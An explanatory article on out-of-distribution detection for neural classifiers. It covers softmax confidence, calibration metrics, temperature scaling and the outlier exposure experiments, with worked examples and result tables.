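# Out-of-distribution detection and outlier exposure as tests of a classifier's confidence

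## How a classifier's confidence is measured and tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs into ten kinds of object, or news stories by subject. A neural network classifier computes a probability for every class, and the largest is its confidence in its answer. Many papers call this the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A hospital could accept the network's reading of a scan when the confidence is 99% and pass the scan to a radiologist when it is 55%.

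That plan works only if the confidence is meaningful, but a network computes a confidence for any input. Given a photograph of a truck, a network trained to classify handwritten digits will still output a digit with a percentage attached. The truck is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a different source than the training data. A new handwritten digit from the original source would be in-distribution. In most tests, the OOD inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, so no answer could be right.

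Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a classifier was trained on, and the easiest way to do it is to check whether the classifier's confidence drops. Outlier exposure and pre-training both affect this drop. Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated examples, while pre-training trains it on a broad dataset before the task itself. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition address nearly the same problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have pursued these separately, with little borrowing between fields.

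### From class scores to probabilities

The final layer of the network produces one number per class, of any size and sign. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing them by their sum makes the K probabilities add up to one, whether or not any class fits the input. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, 0 and 0 give the first class 58%, and so do logits of 11, 10 and 10. The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which might have indicated that the input resembles none of the classes. Each output is a conditional probability, the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the K classes. The truck belongs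 to none of the ten digit classes, but their probabilities still add up to 100%.

A classifier's confidence, p, is the highest of its K class probabilities. Because these sum to one, p is at least 1/K, so a ten-class network's confidence is at least 10% even on pure static. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) rescaled confidence to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), so that equal probabilities for all classes give a score of zero. They also tried adding a class for rejected inputs, but found that networks with this class were worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than ordinary networks.

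In practice, confidence is rarely near its minimum. If one of ten logits is 3 above the others, which are equal, the confidence is 69%. At 5 above it is 94%, and at 7 above it is 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence mistakes to this fast growth of the exponential, which lets a modest change in the logits change the probabilities substantially. They also note that the probabilities are rarely spread evenly, even for inputs that fit no class.

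### Three questions about one number

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction made with confidence p should have probability p of being correct.

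Misclassification detection means separating a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on in-distribution inputs. Only the order of the confidence scores matters. If every right answer gets 0.51 and every wrong one gets 0.50, the separation is perfect, even though the scores barely differ.

OOD detection also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but it compares inputs that have a right answer with inputs that have none. A network could give its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers and still be confident about static, or it could rank its mistakes poorly but give static low confidence.

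A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A network that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help identify the 10% it gets wrong. Confidence can also rank answers usefully without being calibrated. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that answers with higher confidence tend to be more accurate even before any calibration step.

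The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. If each input has an outlier score, such as its negative confidence, the AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The same measure applies to misclassification detection, with wrong answers in place of OOD inputs.

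Suppose a classifier reports the confidences in the first row of this table, and someone then cubes each one.

| | In-distribution inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Confidence cubed | 0.97, 0.86, 0.73, 0.22 | 0.91, 0.34, 0.13, 0.03 |

Pairing each in-distribution input with each OOD input makes 16 pairs. The in-distribution score of 0.99 is higher than all four OOD scores. The 0.95 and the 0.90 are each higher than three, all except the 0.97, and the 0.60 is higher than two. The in-distribution score is therefore higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Cubing keeps all eight scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 75%.

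Cubing the confidence scores does change calibration, but the direction depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose the classifier got all four in-distribution inputs right. Its accuracy on them is 100%, and cubing lowers its average confidence from 86% to 69%, which makes calibration worse. If all eight inputs are counted, the OOD answers must be marked wrong, so accuracy is 50%. Cubing then lowers average confidence from 74% to 52%, which looks like an improvement. A respectable AUROC is compatible with either set of numbers, so it doesn't show that a reported confidence of 97% is accurate.

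### Base rates, thresholds and the two meanings of FPR95

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. In the invented case, the AUPR is 83%, computed by averaging the precision each time the detector catches another OOD input. If there were ten times as many in-distribution inputs with the same confidences, the AUPR would fall to 59%, while the AUROC would still be 75%. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of OOD inputs in the test, so an AUPR means little unless that share is known. Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD input for every five in-distribution ones, so a random detector would score about 17% in their tests.

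Anyone who deploys a detector must also choose a threshold, and the literature uses two 95% criteria that are easy to confuse. In the example of the eight uncubed confidences, detecting at least 95% of the four OOD inputs means detecting all four, so the detector must flag every input with a confidence up to and including 0.97. This also flags three of the four in-distribution inputs, so the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 75%. Alternatively, the detector could accept at least 95% of the in-distribution inputs, which again means all four. It must then accept every input with a confidence of 0.60 or higher, including the OOD inputs at 0.97 and 0.70, so the miss rate at 95% acceptance is 50%.

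Papers use "FPR95", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, for two different quantities, depending on which class they call positive. Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call in-distribution inputs positive, so theirs is a miss rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this second convention.

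Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers differ on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are the positive class, and that some never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that studies cite one another but switch between the two calculations without explanation. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but AUPR and FPR95 change, so a reader who compares FPR95 values across papers without checking the convention may be comparing false alarms with misses.

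Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also simulated scores from nine imaginary detectors and showed that detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how far apart they place in-distribution and OOD inputs. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the test inputs. If the gap between the two groups is tiny, a small error in the threshold ruins the detector. To address this, they propose the area under the threshold curve, which averages false alarms and misses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. It favors scores close to 0 for in-distribution inputs and close to 1 for OOD inputs. They concede that this can conflict with calibration, since a calibrated score should be near the middle when the case is doubtful.

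### The datasets that recur

Most experiments in this field reuse a few public image collections. An experimenter trains a classifier on one collection and uses images from the others as out-of-distribution (OOD) test inputs.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small color photographs (32 × 32 pixels), such as automobiles and trucks | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format, with different classes | 100 | 50,000 |
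| SVHN | House-number digits cropped from Google Street View | 10 | 604,388 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 200 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | Large photographs of many kinds of thing | 1,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes | 365 | About 1.8 million |
| Textures | Pictures of surfaces and patterns, mainly an OOD test set | – | – |

Test results depend heavily on which two datasets are paired. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the CIFAR-100 images are near OOD because they resemble the training data. Random noise and the Textures images are far OOD because they look nothing like it. No sharp border separates near from far OOD. An average over many test sets can hide a failure on the near ones.

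Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that doesn't change their correct labels. For example, a photograph of a truck in fog is still a photograph of a truck, so a classifier that labels it a truck with high confidence has made no mistake.

### The baseline detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the maximum softmax probability the baseline for OOD detection. They took image, text and speech classifiers trained in the usual way, treated low confidence as a sign that an input was out of distribution, and measured how well this worked, partly to give later researchers a result to improve on.

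Confidence separated the classifiers' right answers from their wrong ones rather well, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. But wrong answers still had an average confidence of 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and they could be detected only because confidence in right answers was even higher.

Softmax confidence also separated OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, but it was too high on the OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence distinguished its test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95% and from random noise with an AUROC of 97%, yet its average confidence on the noise was 77%. The CIFAR-100 classifier was also 77% confident on noise, where an even spread over its hundred classes would have been 1%. The digit classifier reached 91% on noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities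 "are not directly useful as confidence estimates" but still make a serviceable detector.

The baseline performed worse when the OOD inputs were closer to the training data. For a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested on five others, the AUROC was 75%. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The AUROC was 80% on tweets but 61% on weblogs, whose style is nearer to newspaper prose, and the tagger's average confidence on weblogs was 93%. The weblog result is weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems, because words in weblogs still have correct labels. The test therefore mixes near OOD with covariate shift, and it isn't clear that confidence should drop.

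In their speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed recordings with noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains, quietly enough that a human listener could still follow the speaker. One recognizer's transcription errors more than doubled under this noise, and its confidence separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of at least 98% for every kind of noise. A second recognizer, built differently, had an error rate of 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech, and its AUROC ranged from 68% to 94% depending on the noise. These results suggest that confidence followed the loss of accuracy more closely than the unfamiliarity of the input. The second recognizer's confidence was mediocre at detecting unfamiliar input, but that doesn't mean it was poor at detecting mistakes, because the noise caused few extra mistakes.

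Hendrycks and Gimpel thought that detecting abnormal inputs could matter in its own right, and they trained an add-on network to do it. The network learned from clean recordings and from copies with artificial noise, of kinds that did not appear in the test. Average AUROC for the second recognizer rose from 80% to 97%. The baseline could therefore be beaten from the start, though this required training a network on some abnormal examples. It is still in use. Of the nine OOD detection methods in Salehi and colleagues' summary table, four score inputs by the maximum softmax probability, including the baseline itself and outlier exposure.

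### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Researchers estimate calibration over groups of predictions, because a single prediction made with a confidence of 0.83 is either right or wrong. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count more. Suppose there are two bins of 100 predictions each, one with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.3. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so the ECE is 20% and the RMS error is the square root of (0.01 + 0.09) / 2, or about 22%.

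Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into 15 bins of equal width, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put about 100 predictions in each bin.

Neither measure exposes rare, confident mistakes well. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has zero error on both. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a soft F1 score, where higher is better. It defines the doubt about an answer as one minus the confidence. The score is twice the total doubt on wrong answers, divided by the sum of the total doubt on all answers and the number of wrong answers.

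Guo and colleagues used ECE to show that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, nearly all of it from overconfidence. They attribute this to training that minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can only lower the loss further by pushing those probabilities closer to one. This also raises its confidence on new data beyond its accuracy. In their experiments, deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained with weaker regularization tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors caused the difference.

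Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every logit by one positive number T before applying the softmax. A T above one flattens the probabilities, and as T grows the confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A T below one sharpens the probabilities, pushing the confidence toward 100%. To choose T, one freezes the network and minimizes the negative log-likelihood on labeled examples that it did not train on. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which replaces T with a full matrix of adjustable numbers, overfitted the small validation set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

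Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number T, so it changes neither their order nor the predicted class. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear correction of the logits with this property. They also give an equivalent method, which raises each class probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one.

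Unlike cubing the confidences in the invented case, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence when there are three or more classes, because it rescales each input's probabilities to sum to 1. It can therefore change an AUROC. Suppose one input has class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher confidence. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives the first a confidence of 51% and the second 63%.

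Liang and colleagues built a detector named ODIN, which combines a temperature with small adjustments to the input image. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN cut the share of Tiny ImageNet images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. A temperature chosen to separate CIFAR-10 images from OOD images may not produce calibrated confidence scores, and the gain may not carry over to other OOD data. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN at the same acceptance rate, it missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 51% of SVHN images.

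One known weakness of temperature scaling appears when the classifier makes no errors on the calibration examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which gives every answer 100% confidence. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in brain-tumor classifiers trained with softened labels. The classifiers were 98–99% accurate on validation scans but underconfident, so the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, which sharpened the probabilities. ECE improved in eight of nine runs. On a harder test set, however, the sharpened probabilities were overconfident, and the negative log-likelihood stayed level or got slightly worse.

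Not all classifiers are overconfident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes underconfidence in CLIP and SigLIP, two large models that match images with text, and corrects it with a low temperature. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision transformers, a newer network design, were better calibrated than the convolutional networks that dominated in 2017.

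The main limitation of temperature scaling for OOD inputs is that, as Guo and colleagues state, it assumes the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution. They therefore fit the temperature without any OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 alone, temperature scaling brought one of their networks to an average gap of 0.5% between confidence and accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues also fitted a temperature to a CIFAR-10 network of the same family, but tested it on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images and counted every answer to an OOD image as wrong. The average gap was 12.6%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different bins.

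## Controlled experiments with outlier exposure

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier after training and uses only familiar inputs, so it can leave the classifier overconfident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues instead changed the training with a method called outlier exposure (OE), which teaches the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for each of a large set of unrelated examples, the auxiliary outliers. The trained network will have low confidence on these outliers. The experiments test whether its confidence also drops on other unfamiliar inputs, since nobody can collect in advance every kind of input a deployed classifier will receive.

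### The loss

Ordinary training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, also called the cross-entropy. Outlier exposure adds a second term:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of H(U; p(x′)).

Here x is a training example with correct class y, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, and p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network computes for x. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. H(U; p) is the cross-entropy from U to the network's output:

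H(U; p) = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K) / K.

The loss on outliers reaches its minimum, log K, when all K probabilities are equal. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count relative to the classification task. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and chose these values so that classification accuracy would barely change.

Suppose a ten-class network assigns an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. With natural logarithms, H is −(ln 0.91 + 9 × ln 0.01) / 10, or 4.15, and its minimum is ln 10, or 2.30. The derivative of H with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K. For the top class, that is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81, and multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives 0.405. Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.405 and raises each of the other nine in proportion to 0.045. The derivatives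 are all zero only when every class has a probability of 0.10.

If the same ten probabilities came from an in-distribution photograph and the top class was correct, the first term would push the top logit up with a strength of 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. The correction for a confident answer to an outlier is therefore more than four times as strong as the reinforcement for an equally confident correct answer.

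Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, and the 0.91 contributes less than 0.01, so the loss doesn't simply penalize high confidence. If the network gave two classes 0.496 each and the other eight 0.001 each, its confidence would fall to about 50%, but H would rise to 5.67.

### The main experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues trained each network in the usual way, fine-tuned a copy with the outlier term, and compared how well the two detected OOD inputs, using low confidence as the sign of such an input. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they used a 40-layer Wide Residual Network, a common type of image classifier. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned the copy for another 10 at a much lower learning rate. For Places365, they fine-tuned an existing 18-layer network for 5 epochs. The text classifiers were small recurrent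 networks, which read a text word by word. They trained these for 5 epochs and fine-tuned the copies for 2.

The auxiliary outliers for SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 images from the web. Those images were too low-resolution for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, so the outliers for those classifiers came from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The outliers for the text classifiers were sentences from Wikipedia articles.

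Hendrycks and colleagues then tested each classifier on eight to ten OOD test sets, including random noise, computer-drawn blobs, textures, scenes and objects from other datasets. To keep the auxiliary outliers separate from the test images, they removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images and every image in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from ImageNet-22K. They chose λ using other outliers, which included uniform noise and training images that they cut into shuffled tiles, blended in pairs or inverted in color. Some competing methods of the time were tuned separately for each OOD test set, which is impossible when the unfamiliar inputs are not known in advance.

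The table gives averages over all the OOD test sets and ten runs. The false-alarm rates are at a 95% detection rate, or 90% for the three text datasets in the lower half.

| Task | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, with OE | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
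| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (subjects of posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

For SST with outlier exposure, the paper's main text gives averages of 27.3% and 89.3%, as in the table, but a summary row in the appendix gives 25.3% and 90.1%. The ten individual results in the appendix average to the main text's figures, so those are probably correct.

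These improvements are large, and accuracy fell only slightly. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. A different design, the All Convolutional Network, also improved. Its false alarm rate fell from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 25.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

The SVHN results are good evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input. The SVHN classifier sorts house-number digits, and its auxiliary outliers were photographs of everyday things. The test sets included emojis and photographed letters, which look very different from those photographs. False alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on the emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on the letters. Letters are near OOD for a digit classifier, though ordinary training already separated them well from digits, with an AUROC of 97.9%.

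Some of the text results are harder to interpret. One of the OOD test sets for the film-review classifier was IMDB, another collection of film reviews, and outlier exposure raised the AUROC on it from 54.3% to 85.9%. In OOD detection, lower confidence on these reviews counts as a success. But IMDB reviews are also either positive or negative, so the classifier's two classes still apply to them, and lower confidence is a loss if the classifier would have judged them correctly. The AUROC doesn't measure whether it would have judged them correctly.

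A network trained with outlier exposure can detect OOD inputs better with H(U; p) than with confidence. Training minimizes H(U; p) on outliers, so a low value indicates an OOD input. Using this score instead of confidence lowered the false-alarm rate further, from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The largest difference was on one kind of random noise, where the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC was 76.5% with confidence and 97.1% with H(U; p). Very small probabilities change H(U; p) a great deal but hardly affect the maximum probability, and with 200 classes there are many of them.

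### Where outlier exposure hardly helped

Averages over the eight test sets combine very different results. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure raised the AUROC by an average of 22 points on noise and blobs and 13 points on textures, house numbers and scenes. It raised the AUROC by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 images, the test set most similar to the training data. The next table compares this result with others in which the OOD images resemble the training data or come from a related collection.

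| Classifier | OOD test images | False alarms, before and after OE | AUROC, before and after OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% → 28.0% | 87.9% → 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% → 62.1% | 75.4% → 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% → 11.6% | 72.8% → 97.9% |
| Places365 | Objects from ImageNet | 86.3% → 65.3% | 63.0% → 86.5% |
| Places365 | 69 unseen types of scene | 87.3% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 63.1% |

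The problem is clearest with the Places365 classifier. To catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes, it must also flag 87.5% of the scenes it knows, which makes it useless for this purpose. Its auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which mostly shows objects, and it became much better at flagging objects as unfamiliar. It seems to have learned to tell scenes from objects, which doesn't help it detect an unfamiliar type of scene.

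This also makes the Tiny ImageNet result less impressive than it looks. The OOD test images were near OOD because they came from ImageNet classes the classifier had never seen, and its AUROC on them rose by 25 points. But the auxiliary outliers also came from ImageNet, from other classes, so the classifier had trained on thousands of ImageNet images outside its 200 classes. Someone deploying a classifier rarely has auxiliary outliers so similar to the inputs that will cause trouble.

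A shared source isn't enough, however. The CIFAR images also appear in 80 Million Tiny Images, and exposure to the rest of that collection helped the CIFAR-10 classifier detect CIFAR-100 images but barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100's hundred classes cover a much wider range of objects than CIFAR-10's ten, so a picture of a truck or an animal is more likely to resemble one of them. Another is that removing the CIFAR images from the auxiliary set doesn't remove other photographs of the same things. If some auxiliary images show objects from the hundred classes, one term of the loss trains the classifier to be confident about those objects while the other trains it to be uncertain.

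Outlier exposure can also fail on far OOD inputs. On images whose pixel values were each randomly −1 or 1, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC rose only from 62.0% to 65.1%. The auxiliary outliers were all real photographs, and the classifier's low confidence on them did not carry over to this noise.

### Which outliers work

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the auxiliary outliers to find out what made the method work. They made the easiest kind, artificial outliers, by adding noise to training images. The network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

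More sophisticated artificial outliers helped a little. Lee and colleagues (2018) had trained a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that learns to produce images, to generate examples near the boundaries between the classifier's classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used that paper's code, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but false alarms also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised the AUROC to 97.2% and cut false alarms to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% with the GAN and to 77.9% after exposure to real images. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the GAN method, because Lee and colleagues had tuned it for each OOD test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues ran it once with default settings.

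The variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and more classes added almost nothing. Most of the experiments used about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and 50,000 images from the collection worked nearly as well.

In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as its auxiliary outliers hardly improved on ordinary training. This suggests that longer training does not explain the gains from outlier exposure in the other experiments. The networks with outlier exposure had trained for ten epochs longer than the ordinary networks they were compared with, but this CIFAR-100 classifier and the classifiers that saw noisy copies also had additional training and gained little or nothing.

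The auxiliary outliers don't have to resemble later OOD inputs, as the digit classifier's results on emojis show, but it is more important that they resemble the in-distribution data. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training texts. Without this step, a network can satisfy the loss by detecting a superficial difference, such as formatting, that may be absent from later OOD inputs. The exact source of the outliers was less important. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the film-review classifier's average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

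Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the auxiliary outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse, which suggests that the network learns something from easy outliers that it does not learn from difficult ones.

The timing of outlier exposure also mattered. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start had a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning. Its classification error was 4.26%, lower than the 5.16% of ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for their main experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

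Outlier exposure also helps models that have no classes. PixelCNN++ is a density model, which estimates how probable an image is under its training data and so can be used to flag improbable images as unfamiliar. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probabilities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images. Its AUROC as a detector was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. They then fine-tuned it with a loss that penalizes the model unless the negative log-probability of an outlier exceeds that of a training image by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC on SVHN rose to 75.8%, but at the threshold that detected 95% of SVHN images, the model still flagged 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't come only from the softmax, and replacing the classifier with a density model doesn't fix it by itself.

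### A withdrawn dataset

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say this was because it contained biased, offensive and prejudicial images. They instead use 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks and colleagues had prepared. 300,000 images should be plenty, because the results had depended little on the number of images.

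Other researchers have used different sources of outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the outliers for its main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the task nor the OOD test sets. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet-21K for ImageNet.

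The new sources change how the scores should be interpreted. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary outlier exposure missed no OOD images on two of the five test sets, iSUN and a resized version of LSUN, but it missed 44.9% on Places365. This gap is suspicious because all three are collections of scenes. Shrinking the pictures may have left similar traces in the auxiliary outliers and the two easy test sets, and the network may be detecting those traces. They would be the image equivalent of the superficial differences that Hendrycks and colleagues found in their text experiments.

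### Softer targets for the outliers

Most later work keeps the two-part loss and changes one of its parts. Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target. If a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus belongs to none of the classes but resembles a truck more than a cat. Training the network to give all three classes the same probability discards this information. Wan and colleagues call this over-softening and argue that it narrows the gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs.

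Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits for an outlier by a temperature T, which is learned during training, and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. Another loss term pushes these probabilities toward uniform. For the earlier output of 0.91 and nine times 0.01, a temperature of 2 gives a target of about 0.51 for the top class and 0.05 for each of the others. If the target is held fixed, the gradient on the top logit before weighting is 0.91 − 0.51 = 0.40, compared with 0.81 for a uniform target. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform distribution and AOE becomes ordinary outlier exposure.

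Wan and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on three tasks. The third, ImageNet-200, uses 200 of the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the outliers come from the other 800. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance, which are not comparable with the false-alarm rates above.

| Task and OOD type | Ordinary network: misses / AUROC | OE: misses / AUROC | AOE: misses / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
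| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% / 88.0% | 19.8% / 94.8% | 17.4% / 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% / 90.7% | 13.1% / 96.0% | 10.6% / 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% / 80.3% | 30.7% / 88.3% | 30.1% / 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% / 77.8% | 54.8% / 81.4% | 46.1% / 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% / 83.3% | 52.6% / 84.5% | 50.8% / 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% / 90.1% | 35.2% / 88.2% | 33.1% / 89.2% |

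Outlier exposure reduced misses on near OOD for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 30.7%, but this is an average over two test sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The network with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which also supplied its auxiliary outliers, and 76.7% on CIFAR-10. AOE had almost the same AUROC on CIFAR-10, 76.8%. The CIFAR-10 test is as hard as it was in the original experiment eight years earlier, which used a different network and different outliers.

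Near OOD detection improved slightly on the other two tasks. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, AOE raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 90.5% to 91.7%. On ImageNet-200, the difference between an ordinary network and either form of outlier exposure was small, and far OOD detection had a lower AUROC with outlier exposure than without it. The large gains of 2018 evidently do not carry over to every set of larger photographs.

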